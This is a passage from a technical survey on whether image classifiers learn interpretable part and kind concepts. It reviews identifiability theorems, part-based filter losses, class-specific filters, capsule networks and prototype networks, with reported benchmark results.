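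Mixing the features still doesn't change the fit, but a predictor may then need more of them. Suppose a task depends only on fins, and its predictor may use only one feature. With the true features, fins and tails, the predictor's weights are (1, 0). After the features are rotated by 45 degrees, it needs the weights (0.71, 0.71), which use two features and exceed the limit. Lachapelle and colleagues proved that with infinitely many suitable tasks, the best representation within these limits matches the true features up to order and scale.

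Tasks that use the same features must weight them in freely varying proportions, so a fixed list of yes-or-no tasks that each use several features isn't enough. For every feature, the tasks that don't use it must also, between them, use all the others.

A classifier for 20 super-classes is a single task that uses all of its features. Treating each super-class as its own yes-or-no task gives 20 tasks, but the list is still fixed. These tasks also fail the second condition for sub-classes. Only the "fish" task uses the trout feature or the shark feature, and it uses both, so every task that leaves out one also leaves out the other. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that some groups of features would stay entangled in such a case.

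Fins help identify both fish and aquatic mammals, and scales help identify both fish and reptiles, so different labels depend on different combinations of parts. This is a reason to expect super-class labels to align units with parts more readily than with kinds, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it for so few tasks.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the method on images of rendered shapes with known factors, where each label was a weighted sum of a few factors plus noise. With a well-chosen penalty, the units matched the factors closely even when the factors were strongly correlated. A comparison method that assumes the factors are independent did much worse when they were strongly correlated. Lachapelle and colleagues left open how to choose the penalty's strength, because accuracy on new images doesn't measure whether the units match the factors.

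Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, obtained a similar result by comparing classes. Their model includes a table of each class's concepts. For example, a shark has "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and a turtle has "ocean" and "shell". If the fitted table is as sparse as possible, the units for concepts unique to one class don't depend on the other class's concepts. The unit for "shell" then doesn't depend on any of the shark's concepts, and the units for "predator" and "sleek body" don't depend on "ocean" or "shell", though they may still mix "predator" with "sleek body". If the classes are diverse enough, every concept that varies between them is identifiable up to order and an invertible function of each unit. The theorem assumes nothing about the mathematical form of the data-generating process except that it is smooth and invertible.

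Of all the theorems here, this one is closest to the 2016 hypothesis, since class labels are its only supervision. But super-classes fit it poorly, because the concepts must be independent once the class is known. Zheng and colleagues give the example of wings and feathers, which are related in general but may be independent among birds. Spots and a slim body, however, aren't independent among fish if both are typical of trout. Comparing "fish" with other labels would also put everything unique to trout and everything unique to sharks in the same group. The theorem also requires a model that reproduces the distribution of pictures in each class, which a classifier doesn't have to do.

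### Non-negative units and the cost of activity

ReLU and penalties on activity require no extra labels. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, asked when these constraints lead each unit to represent a single factor. Suppose each activation is a weighted sum of independent factors, each ranging from −1 to 1, plus a constant large enough to keep the activation from falling below zero. A unit that represents one factor with a weight of 1 needs a constant of 1. A unit that represents two factors with weights of 0.71 each needs a constant of 1.41, because both factors can be at their lowest at the same time.

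The larger constant makes the mixed unit more active on average. If the factors are uniformly distributed, two aligned units have a total average squared activation of 2.67, compared with 4.67 for two mixed units. Whittington and colleagues proved that for a fixed total variance, the least active representation of this form never represents more than one factor in a unit.

The researchers then trained small networks to predict six linear mixtures of six factors. In linear networks, units specialised only when the activations were non-negative and the loss penalised both activity and weights. In deep ReLU networks, every layer specialised when the inputs were a linear mixture of the factors. When they cubed the inputs, only the later layers specialised.

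A sparsity penalty did not produce alignment in these experiments, even though it favours the right axes for the trout and the shark. The difference may be due to the kind of factor. For two independent factors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average sum of absolute values is 1 on the original axes but 0.94 after a 45-degree rotation, so the penalty favours the mixed axes. Sparsity suits concepts that are absent from most pictures, such as dolphins and fins, but works poorly for size or lighting, which every picture has.

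The case for ReLU is also weaker than it first appeared. Whittington and colleagues later corrected their theorem about networks that reconstruct data from their activations, because it is false unless the activations are assumed to be linear in the factors. Their counterexample has four ReLU units and two factors, e₁ and e₂. One pair of units encodes the positive and negative halves of (e₁ + e₂)/√2, and the other pair does the same for (e₁ − e₂)/√2. No unit needs a constant, since each outputs zero when its half is absent. All four units mix the two factors, yet their total squared activity is half that of the best linear representation. Four units that encoded the halves of e₁ and e₂ separately would have the same total squared activity, so the constraints don't favor aligned units here.

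Super-class labels would not satisfy the corrected assumptions either. The kinds within a super-class aren't independent factors, since a fish that is a trout can't also be a shark. The theorem also requires the output to depend on every factor, but a network can score "fish" correctly after discarding the difference between trout and sharks.

### Recovering a hidden hierarchy

None of these results assumes a hierarchy. *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studies variables arranged in levels, where each is produced by its parents above and only the lowest level is visible. It assumes that every hidden variable has at least two children with no other parent and that siblings do not influence one another. It also assumes that the process producing the variables is smooth and preserves information about the hidden ones.

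The method isolates the information that one visible variable shares with all the others. Anything they share must come through the variable's parents, so this step recovers the parents. The method then treats the recovered variables as visible and repeats the step one level up, with checks for variables that have several parents or that influence each other. Kong and colleagues proved that it recovers the whole graph and identifies each hidden variable up to an invertible map.

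However, a variable may have several dimensions, and an invertible map can mix them. If the variable for a fish's shape has ten dimensions, the method produces a group of ten units for shape, and no single unit needs to have a clear meaning. Only a one-dimensional variable would have its own unit. In a test on answers to a personality questionnaire with six questions for each of five traits, the method grouped the questions by trait but left out some it could not place.

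Discrete concepts leave less ambiguity, because a choice between trout and shark can't be rotated by 45 degrees. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models*, showed how to recover such concepts from unlabelled pictures in principle:

1. Pictures with the same discrete description form a connected surface, because lighting, size and angle vary continuously. Surfaces for different descriptions never meet, so the surface that a picture lies on determines its description.
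2. The lowest-level concepts affect different parts of the picture, and no concept affects only a subset of what another affects. This makes it possible to split the description into separate concepts, such as the shapes of a dog's ears and eyes.
3. A table of how often the states of these concepts occur together reveals the level above. If ears and eyes are related only through the breed, the number of breeds limits the rank of the table.

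The lowest-level concepts are identifiable up to their order and the names of their states, and the hierarchy up to a set of graphs that the data can't distinguish. On nine simulated hierarchies, Kong and colleagues recovered the graph with F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.98, while an earlier method that can't handle higher levels scored 0.63 to 0.69.

This theorem suits parts better than kinds. Ears and eyes occupy different regions, as step 2 requires, but being a trout affects the whole fish. The kind would have to appear one level up, to explain why certain fins, markings and body shapes occur together. The surfaces in step 1 are also idealised because the theorem assumes unlimited data. With 2,500 pictures of fish, real surfaces may be too close together to separate.

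Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, reversed the direction of the hierarchy to describe parts more faithfully. They treat "bicycle" as a condition that only certain arrangements of wheels, frame and handlebars satisfy, so the parts depend on one another. If the bicycle produced each part independently, nothing would ensure that the parts fit together. When the connections between levels are sparse, the concepts are identifiable up to their order and an invertible function of each, even if they vary continuously. They applied sparsity constraints to image generators and extracted graphs of concepts at several levels without class labels.

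Other theorems use information that separate photographs lack. *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (2025) covers data that change over time. Recovering all L levels of a hierarchy jointly requires 2L + 1 consecutive observations, and sparse connections then separate the individual variables. For text, *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) proves that every level of a discrete hierarchy is identifiable up to the names of its states. Its proof merges lower-level combinations that lead to the same predictions, so any distinction that affects nothing else disappears.

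All these hierarchical theorems require the model to match the distribution of the data. A classifier trained on super-classes has to match only the probabilities of 20 labels, so it can ignore most of the dependence between parts that would reveal the hierarchy. Training the classifier to model the pictures as well would bring it closer to the theorems' assumptions. Fixing in advance how sub-concepts combine into labels would add a different kind of information, but it can still permit reasoning shortcuts, in which every label is correct but the units have the wrong meanings.

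## Losses that tie each filter to one image region

Parts, unlike kinds, each have their own place in a picture, so a loss on location can favour filters for parts without anyone marking where the parts are. Zhang, Wu and Zhu added such a loss to the top convolutional layers of image classifiers in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017). The loss was meant to make each filter fire at a single position in pictures of one class and not fire in pictures of any other class.

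### One peak or silence

Take the map of one filter, an n × n grid of activations xᵢⱼ with negative values already set to zero. Zhang and colleagues compare it with n² + 1 templates of the same size. Each of the n² positive templates describes a single peak at one position. Its entry at a position d steps from the peak, counted along rows and columns, is

t = τ · max(1 − βd/n, −1),

where τ is a small constant and β is 4. The remaining template describes silence and has the value −τ everywhere. On a 14 × 14 map, the entries of a positive template are above zero only within three steps of the peak, which makes a diamond of 25 positions out of 196.

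The fit between a map and a template is Σ xᵢⱼtᵢⱼ, which rises with activity inside the diamond and falls with activity outside it. The probability of a map given a template is p(x|T) = exp(Σ xᵢⱼtᵢⱼ)/Z_T, where Z_T adds up the exponentials over the training pictures. The loss is minus the mutual information between maps and templates:

Loss = −Σ_T p(T) Σₓ p(x|T) log [p(x|T)/p(x)].

It is low when each map fits one template much better than the others, so that the map shows either where the part is or that the part is absent. The exact gradient involves every template, so the method approximates it with the one that ought to fit. For each filter and picture, training works as follows:

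1. The network finds the highest activation in the map and selects the positive template centred there.
2. It multiplies the map by this template, sets negative results to zero and passes the rest to the next layer. This mask applies to every picture, in testing as well as in training.
3. The filter's target class is the class whose pictures activate it most on average.
4. If the picture belongs to the target class, the loss pulls the map towards the selected positive template. Otherwise it pulls the map towards silence.
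5. Training adds this gradient, with a small weight, to the gradient of the classification loss.

Nobody chooses which part or class a filter will represent. But the picture's label now affects the filter directly in step 4, as well as through the gradient from the output.

### Class entropy and spatial entropy

Apart from a constant, the loss is the sum of two entropies:

H(T′|X) + Σₓ p(T⁺, x) H(T⁺|X = x).

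T′ has only two values, silence and a peak anywhere, so H(T′|X) is the uncertainty, given the map, about whether the picture belongs to the target class. H(T⁺|X = x) is the uncertainty about where the peak is. It is 0 bits if only one position fits and 2 bits if four fit equally well. A filter that fires on both eyes of a cat therefore has a higher loss than a filter for the left eye alone. Zhang and colleagues chose this because they assumed that shapes recurring across an object are more likely to be textures than parts.

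The class entropy discourages filters for shared parts. Under the super-class labels of CIFAR-100, a fin filter would have to target either fish or aquatic mammals, and the loss would then suppress it on the other. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a longer account of the method, explicitly assumes that no two classes share a part. Yet shared parts were the reason to expect super-class labels to work better for parts than for kinds.

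The loss doesn't suit filters for kinds within a class either. It trains a filter to produce a map with a peak for every fish picture, but a filter for trout should not activate on sharks. The loss best suits a filter for a part that all fish have and no other class has.

### Scores on six animals

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on datasets where annotators had marked the parts of animals. In one task, a network had to distinguish pictures of one of six animals in Pascal VOC Part from other pictures. To score a filter, they took the region covered by its top 0.5% of activations, as in Network Dissection, but compared that region with each part one picture at a time and required an IoU above 0.2. A filter's score is the share of pictures in which it meets this threshold for the part it matches most often. The table gives averages over the six animals.

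| | Part score, ordinary | Part score, with mask and loss | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with mask and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 95.40% | 93.93% |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 96.82% | 94.17% |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 97.74% | 95.47% |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 98.66% | 95.39% |

The part scores rose in all four networks, but VGG-16 made more than three times as many errors. When one VGG-16 was trained with the usual softmax loss to tell all six animals apart, the part score rose from 0.723 to 0.897 and accuracy rose from 89.71% to 91.60%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that filters with a clear meaning early in training made later learning easier. However, the modified networks also had an extra convolutional layer, which may explain some of the gain.

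In the 2017 paper, the filters usually responded to heads, the most distinctive part of most animals. Zhang and colleagues later named the filters by hand and found more variety. About 90% of the cat filters responded to eyes, ears, or the nose and mouth, but 75% of the horse filters and 52% of the sheep filters responded to the torso. A torso is large and lies near the middle of a cropped picture, so a compact filter can respond to it without being very specific.

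### What the mask contributes

The part score uses each map after the mask has removed everything outside one diamond. A filter that fires on a cat's head and leg may therefore fail the test without the mask but pass with it, because the mask keeps only the stronger region. The test is also fairly easy for a compact region to pass. If the region covers 10% of a picture, and half of it lies on a head that covers 15%, the IoU is 5/(10 + 15 − 5) = 0.25, which is enough to pass.

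Zhang and colleagues separated the two ingredients by training networks with the mask but without the loss. They also used a measure that doesn't depend on the size of the active region. Location instability records how much the distance from a filter's peak to a landmark, such as the centre of the head, varies between pictures, as a fraction of the picture's diagonal. For the top layer of VGG-16 on the six animals, it was

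- 0.139 in the ordinary network,
- 0.125 with an extra ordinary layer,
- 0.094 with the mask alone, and
- 0.096 with the mask and the loss.

The loss therefore added nothing in the top layer. The mask can't move a filter's peak, because the mask's largest entry is at that peak, so the improvement must have another cause. The top layer may improve because it receives maps that were already masked in the layer below. The loss helped a little in that lower layer, where instability was 0.139 in an ordinary network, 0.134 with the mask alone and 0.126 with both the mask and the loss.

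The loss had a clearer effect on the maps before masking. In VGG-16, the share of a filter's activation inside the diamond rose from 37.0% with the mask alone to 56.6% with the loss. The filters also became more specific to one class. In networks trained with the softmax loss, their average peak was about 21 times as high on the target class as on others with the filter loss, and 11 times as high without it. The two entropies are meant to produce both changes, but neither change establishes that the active patch is a part people would name. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a filter may cover the head and neck together, or the place where the torso meets the tail.

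### The pretraining confound

These networks had learned from much more than the six animal labels. All their convolutional layers except the newly added one started with weights from networks trained on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures. ImageNet's labels are finer than the new task's "dog" and "cat", so a filter that distinguishes dogs by the shape of their heads may have developed because ImageNet labels breeds. The researchers also cropped the animals using boxes that annotators had drawn, which gave the network each animal's rough location.

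The ordinary networks started from the same weights and used the same crops, so these advantages can't explain the whole rise in part scores. But they mean the experiments don't meet the conditions of the 2016 hypothesis, in which the network learns only from the labels of its own task. Pretraining is a more serious confound for kinds than for parts, because ImageNet has labels for breeds but not for heads. Even for parts, the experiments don't show whether the loss can create a head filter or only sharpen one that pretraining produced.

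### Groups of filters that fire together

The diamond suits a head better than a wing, and it doesn't suit a stretch of sky at all. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed the templates and asked only that filters agree with one another. They divide a layer into K groups and define the similarity of filters i and j as sᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ + 1, where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between their maps across the training pictures. The loss is

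−Σₖ (Σ sᵢⱼ over i, j in group k) / (Σ sᵢⱼ over i in group k and every j in the layer).

Suppose a layer has two groups of two filters, with a correlation of 0.8 between filters in the same group and 0 between filters in different groups. The similarities within a group, including each filter's similarity with itself, add up to 2 + 1.8 + 1.8 + 2 = 7.6. The similarities with the other group add up to 4, so the ratio is 7.6/11.6 = 0.66. If all four filters had correlations of 0.8, the ratio would fall to 7.6/14.8 = 0.51. The loss therefore favours filters that fire in the same places as others in their group and in different places from filters in other groups.

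Shen and colleagues learn the groups during training, alternating between updating the weights over one pass through the training pictures and regrouping the filters. They regroup the filters with spectral clustering, a standard method that splits a network of similarities into tightly connected clusters, because finding the partition with the lowest loss for fixed weights is the same problem.

For tasks with several classes, Shen and colleagues add a loss of the same form over pictures. It compares pictures by the average activity of each filter group and is lower when pictures with the same label activate the same groups. Under super-class labels, this would work against "kind" sub-concepts, since a trout and a shark would have to share their groups. They suggest that small differences between the filters in a group could still encode varieties of a part, but their measures don't test this.

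Neither method imposes a tree. The groups of Shen and colleagues lie side by side in one layer, as do the peaks of Zhang and colleagues, and nothing makes an eye filter subordinate to a head filter. Shen and colleagues found more detailed patterns in faces with 16 groups than with 8, but they trained a separate network for each number of groups, so the 16 patterns are not subdivisions of the 8.

### Consistency against a shuffled baseline

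Because these filters can take any shape, Shen and colleagues replaced the part score with two measures, inconsistency and diversity. Inconsistency is the entropy −Σ Pⱼ log Pⱼ, where Pⱼ is the share of a filter's active region that lies on labelled area j (for a cat, the areas are head, torso and tail, legs, and background). A filter whose region is 70% head, 20% torso and 10% background scores 0.80, and one whose region is entirely on the head scores 0. Diversity is the share of pixels that lie in the active regions of at least 20% of the filters. A lower activation threshold raises diversity but usually makes filters less consistent, so they compared networks at equal diversity.

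Their networks were more consistent than both ordinary networks and those of Zhang and colleagues. As a baseline, they shuffled an ordinary network's maps between photographs, overlaying the activity from one photograph on another. Shuffling barely reduced the maps' consistency.

This seems to contradict the part score of 0.495 for an ordinary VGG-16, and the many detectors that Bau and colleagues found in ordinary networks. The results probably differ because the measures include different amounts of each filter's activity. The earlier scores use only the top 0.5% of activations, while equal diversity can require a much lower threshold. People in earlier tests found units much harder to interpret below their highest activations. A filter for whole cats would also score badly on inconsistency, even though it matches a concept well, because its region covers the head, torso and legs.

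The new measures also have limits. Background is a labelled area, so a filter that fires only on background counts as perfectly consistent, whether it responds to sky, grass or both. Diversity measures coverage, so it would be high even if all the filters covered the same large region. In the task with six animals, the only labelled areas are each animal and its background, so the inconsistency score does not measure how consistently filters respond to animal parts.

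The looser prior reduced accuracy less on single animals. VGG-16 reached 97.12%, compared with 98.66% for the ordinary network and 95.39% for Zhang and colleagues' version. With six animals it reached 87.51%, below both. These networks also started from weights derived from ImageNet training, through ordinary networks that the researchers had first trained on the same tasks.

### Filters reserved for one class

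Both groups of researchers tested only a few classes, for a similar reason. If each filter serves one class, a layer of 512 filters has about 85 for each of six animals, but only about 26 for each CIFAR-100 super-class and five for each of the 100 fine classes. Those few filters would have to cover all the parts of a class.

Other methods reserve filters for classes without constraining which part of the object each filter represents. In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) learn a gate between 0 and 1 for each filter-class pair. In some training passes, the gates for the image's true class multiply the activations of the last convolutional layer. A penalty keeps most gates near zero. The network runs without gates in testing. A 20-layer residual network trained this way from scratch on CIFAR-10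 reached 91.9% accuracy, against 91.7% for an ordinary one, so pretraining does not confound this result.

The filters did become important to their classes. After Liang and colleagues removed the filters with strong gates for airplanes, the network no longer recognised airplanes. An ordinary network still recognised them after losing the 10% of its filters that responded most to airplanes. This is causal evidence, which the part scores do not provide, but it concerns a concept that already has a label. If trained on super-classes, the same method would produce filters for "fish". A filter shared by several classes might represent something unlabelled, such as wheels, but nothing in the method makes it do so.

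To measure class specificity, Liang and colleagues calculated the mutual information between a filter's activation and each class, then averaged each filter's highest value over all filters. On CIFAR-10, adding gates raised the score from 0.112 to 0.160. A perfect detector of one class in ten would score 0.325. Their ImageNet scores, 0.63 with gates and 0.55 without, are hard to interpret because they far exceed the limit for one class in a thousand, which is about 0.008.

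*PICNN* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the true label determines which filters stay open, the classifier can infer the label from the pattern of open filters and ignore the image. *PICNN* therefore uses the network's own prediction to choose the filters. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer residual network with ImageNet weights, class specificity was 0.243 for *PICNN*, 0.191 for an ordinary network, 0.132 for the gates of Liang and colleagues, and 0.067 for the compositional network of Shen and colleagues. The compositional network's low score is unsurprising, since its filters are supposed to represent regions. The gates scored below the ordinary network, which contradicts the earlier improvement, but accuracy with gates was only 83.0% in this rerun, so the settings may not have suited the method.

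PICNN reduced accuracy more on datasets with more classes. Accuracy was almost unchanged on CIFAR-10, but it fell from 75.5% to 72.4% on the 100 fine classes of CIFAR-100 and from 61.9% to 55.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

### The cost of selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks benefit from class-specific units in the first place. Their selectivity index for a unit is

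(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its mean on the others. They added the average index to the loss, with a coefficient that could either reward or penalise it. In an 18-layer residual network on Tiny ImageNet, a penalty reduced the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Even the smallest reward they tested lowered accuracy, and a large one brought it down to about 25%.

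Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had merely moved selectivity from individual filters to combinations of them. They searched for the weighted sums of filter outputs with the highest selectivity and found that these had become less selective too. The network had evidently learned a different representation, and it classified at least as well as one trained without the penalty.

This is a warning for methods that force every filter to serve one label, but weaker evidence against sub-concepts. Under super-class labels, a filter that fires only on trout has an index of 1, as does one that fires on all fish and nothing else. A fur filter that fires equally on ten of the 20 super-classes has an index of only 0.36, though it may match its concept perfectly. Rewarding selectivity for labels therefore can't distinguish a trout filter from a fish filter, and it discourages filters for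 concepts that many labels share.

### Looser priors and later alternatives

Recent surveys still group the methods of Zhang and Shen together. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) places them with class-specific filters. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) classes them as constraints on the spatial behaviour of maps. It puts concept bottlenecks in a separate category, for methods that align representations with human concepts. The second survey's division fits the evidence, since a loss on location can make a filter compact or consistent without determining which concept it represents.

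Other researchers raised the compositional network's accuracy by 7.2% when they weighted each training image according to how consistent the network's explanations of it were (*Improving Network Interpretability via Explanation Consistency Evaluation*, 2024).

Some newer work selects or repairs filters instead of constraining them all. *LMPNet for Weakly-supervised Keypoint Discovery* (2025) reports that many filters in a trained network learn only noise, and that even filters with one recognisable pattern are inconsistent when they fire weakly. Its method uses the filters that fire most strongly on each image to find keypoints on objects. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) splits channels that respond to several unrelated concepts into channels that each respond to one. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) returns to building interpretability into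 the network, but its maps show which regions support each class label, so they don't name parts.

*PDiscoFormer* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2024) also relaxes the assumption that parts are small and compact, which it calls very restrictive, by starting from DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels. This improved both part discovery and classification on birds, flowers and a set of objects with labelled parts. Such pretraining avoids the finer labels of ImageNet, but the result then depends more on what the transformer has already learned about objects than on the prior on shape.

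## Architectures that recognise parts before wholes

A head filter could build on filters for eyes and beaks, but a loss that ties each filter to a region treats all the filters in a layer the same way. Two families of networks instead build the relation between parts and wholes into the architecture, and neither needs part labels. In a capsule network, each part predicts the pose of the whole, and the network detects the whole when these predictions agree. A part-prototype network compares image patches with learned examples and adds up the matches to score each class.

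### A vector for each part

Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, replaced single units with capsules, small groups of neurons whose activations form a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that a particular part or object is present, and its direction represents pose properties such as position, size and orientation. If a fin tilts, the vector's direction should change but its length should not. An ordinary filter gives only one number per position, so a lower value could mean either a tilted fin or something that only resembles a fin.

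A capsule i in one layer predicts the pose of every capsule j in the layer above by multiplying its own vector uᵢ by a learned matrix:

ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ.

The matrix describes how the part sits within the whole. For example, it converts the pose of a fin into a predicted pose for the whole fish. The tail's pose gives a second prediction. The two predictions match on a real fish, but they would rarely match if the fin and tail were placed at random.

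The capsule above adds up the predictions it receives and shrinks the sum to a length below 1:

sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼûᵢⱼ and vⱼ = (|sⱼ|² / (1 + |sⱼ|²)) · sⱼ/|sⱼ|.

The coupling cᵢⱼ is the share of capsule i's output that goes to capsule j, and the shares from one capsule add up to 1. The network works them out afresh for every picture, by a procedure called routing by agreement:

1. Each part divides its output equally among the possible wholes.
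2. Each whole computes its vector vⱼ.
3. For each part and whole, the network adds the dot product ûᵢⱼ · vⱼ to a running score, which starts at zero. The product is large when the part's prediction points the same way as the whole's vector.
4. A softmax over each part's scores gives its new shares, and the procedure returns to step 2.

### Routing a fin and a tail

Suppose a picture contains a fin and an upright tail that could belong to a fish or a whale, and a pose is described by two numbers. Both parts predict the pose (2, 0) for a fish. Their predictions for a whale differ, because a whale's tail is horizontal and an upright one would mean that the whale was lying on its side. The fin predicts (0, 2) for a whale, and the tail predicts (2, 0).

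In the first pass, each part sends half of its output to each whole. The sum for the fish is (2, 0), with a squared length of 4, so its vector has length 4/5 = 0.80. The sum for the whale is (1, 1), with a squared length of 2, so its vector has length 2/3 = 0.67. That vector is (0.47, 0.47), so each part's agreement with the whale is 2 × 0.47 = 0.94, compared with 2 × 0.80 = 1.6 for the fish. The fish's new share is e^1.6/(e^1.6 + e^0.94) = 0.66.

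| Pass | Share sent to the fish | Length of fish vector | Length of whale vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.16 |

After three passes, the number Sabour and colleagues recommend, the parts belong almost entirely to the fish. If every capsule ended up with one parent in this way, the active capsules would form a parse tree, a diagram of which parts make up which wholes in that picture.

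### Results on handwritten digits

The original network had two layers of capsules, 1,152 for small fragments and ten for the digits 0 to 9. Training used the class label to adjust the length of each digit capsule's vector. A second loss, which needs no labels for parts, trained the network to reconstruct the digit from its capsule's vector. The researchers chose the number of layers and capsules, and the network had to learn what the fragments were.

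On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, the test error was 0.25%, against 0.39% for a convolutional network. Routing contributed little. With the redrawing loss, using three routing passes instead of one reduced the error from 0.29% to 0.25%. Without that loss, the number of passes made no real difference (0.34% with one and 0.35% with three). Routing mattered more when two digits overlapped and each stroke could belong to either. The error was then 8.1% for the convolutional network, 7.5% with one routing pass and 5.2% with three.

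Sabour and colleagues also varied the 16 numbers in a digit's vector one at a time to see how the drawing changed. One number almost always controlled the width of the digit. Others controlled a local detail, such as the size of the loop in a 6. Nobody had labelled these properties, so this is some evidence of alignment, although the examples were selected and the capsules themselves had labels. The researchers reported no such test of the fragment capsules, where unlabelled parts should have appeared.

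### Do parse trees form?

Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, looked for part-whole trees in 121 versions of the capsule network, with up to eight routing layers. If the trees exist, routing should differ from picture to picture, because pictures contain different objects, and the lengths of the capsule vectors should stay the same when an object turns or moves.

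The variation in a capsule's routing was measured using the standard deviation, across many pictures, of the share it sends to each of its n parents. Each standard deviation was divided by √((1/n)(1 − 1/n)), the value for an ideal router that picks one parent at a time and uses all of them equally often. The results sum to 0 for a capsule with fixed shares and to n for the ideal router.

In ten networks with four routing layers, trained on digits, the averages from bottom to top were 4.50, 1.72, 1.79 and 3.78. A capsule in the middle two layers had only six or seven working parents, but even one that alternated evenly between two of them would score 2.7 or 2.9. Most capsules in these layers therefore sent their output to much the same parents whatever the picture showed. The variation at the top probably comes from the labels, as Mitterreiter and colleagues suggest.

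Digits share strokes, so an upright stroke can belong to a 1, a 4 or a 9, whereas fixed routing suits parts that each belong to only one whole. Two other findings also counted against the trees. Every capsule in the lowest layer was active on every picture, so their activity could not show whether a part was present. And when the researchers rotated, sheared, scaled or shifted a digit, the vectors changed in length as well as direction, and they changed more when the digit was altered more.

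### Capsules that die

In the same ten networks, 56% of the capsules in the third layer and 63% in the fourth were also dead, meaning they stayed close to zero on all pictures. In one network with five routing layers, 29 of the 32 capsules in one layer were dead, leaving three to distinguish ten digits.

The cause is similar to that of the unused units in *Subclass Distillation*. The gradient for a capsule's outgoing matrix is proportional to the capsule's activation, and the gradient for the activation is proportional to the matrix. When both are near zero, neither can grow again. The loss keeps the top capsules active because it acts on them directly, but nothing similar keeps capsules in the intermediate layers active. *Subclass Distillation* used a diversity loss to reactivate its unused units, and the capsule network has no equivalent.

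Deeper trees therefore made the networks worse. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy fell from 79% with two routing layers to 69% with four and 43% with six. Size is also an obstacle, because the original design's routing layer needs 1.5 million weights for MNIST but would need 44 billion for ImageNet pictures of the usual size. The best capsule variant that Mitterreiter and colleagues found had reached 60% on ImageNet, when leading networks of other kinds were at about 90%.

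It is less clear that routing by agreement does harm. Uniform routing, which fixes all the shares in advance, was more accurate on digits, typically by three to six percentage points. On CIFAR-10, routing by agreement was equally or more accurate in all 21 networks the researchers list, although they wrote that uniform routing was more accurate on both datasets. They tested only the original form of routing, and expect but don't show that variants with a similar softmax have the same problems.

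Hinton had already proposed an alternative called GLOM in 2021, which builds parse trees without routing. Each patch of the picture has a stack of vectors, one for each level of the tree, and neighbouring patches that belong to the same part converge on the same vector at that level. A head is then represented by a region of matching vectors. Agglomerator, a 2022 network, implemented a version of this idea. GLOM is further than capsules from the alignment in the 2016 hypothesis, though, because capsules reserve particular neurons for each kind of part, whereas GLOM can use the same neurons to represent a head in one picture and a wheel in another. Only the pattern of activity across those neurons distinguishes the two.

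### Prototypes and patches

Part-prototype networks keep a fixed unit for each part and give up the poses. The first of them was ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, trained to recognise the 200 species of birds in CUB. An ordinary convolutional network turns the picture into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, one per patch. A prototype is a learned vector p of the same size, and its score for a picture is

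max over patches z of log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)],

where ε is a small constant. If ε is 0.0001, a patch that matches the prototype exactly scores 9.2, one at a squared distance of 0.1 scores 2.4, and one at a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. A prototype is in effect a filter that responds to closeness rather than to a weighted sum, so the question of alignment applies to it directly.

Each species has ten prototypes, and a final layer adds up their scores. Training combines the usual classification loss with two others:

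- The cluster loss is the squared distance between a picture's patches and the prototypes of its own class, taken for the closest pair. It pulls at least one patch towards at least one of those prototypes.
- The separation loss is minus the same distance for the prototypes of all other classes. It pushes every patch away from them.

Training also periodically replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training picture of its class, a step called projection. A person can then look at that patch to see what the prototype stands for. Chen and colleagues proved that projection leaves a prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the winning class has a large enough lead. Accuracy was at most 3.5 points below that of the same network without prototypes, and it was higher with two of the six base networks.

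The researchers supplied no part labels, but they cropped the bird images using boxes drawn by annotators and started from ImageNet weights. They also used the narrowest class labels available. With super-class labels, the cluster loss would allow one fish prototype to match trout and another to match sharks, but it would not require prototypes to separate such hidden kinds. Like the class entropy of Zhang and colleagues, the separation loss would discourage the network from learning parts that super-classes share, such as fins.

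### Similar to the network, different to people

A prototype explains a decision only if patches that are close to it in the network also look like it to people. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found that patches close to a prototype can look different from it to people, and that patches that look like it can be far from it in the network.

The first experiment started with a picture in which a head prototype matched the bird's head, and searched for a small change to the pixels that would move the match elsewhere. Changing each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255, too little for people to notice, made the network find the head on the bird's stomach with a very high score. The network still named the right species. This shows that a match can be meaningless, but since such changes don't arise by chance, it doesn't show that matches usually are.

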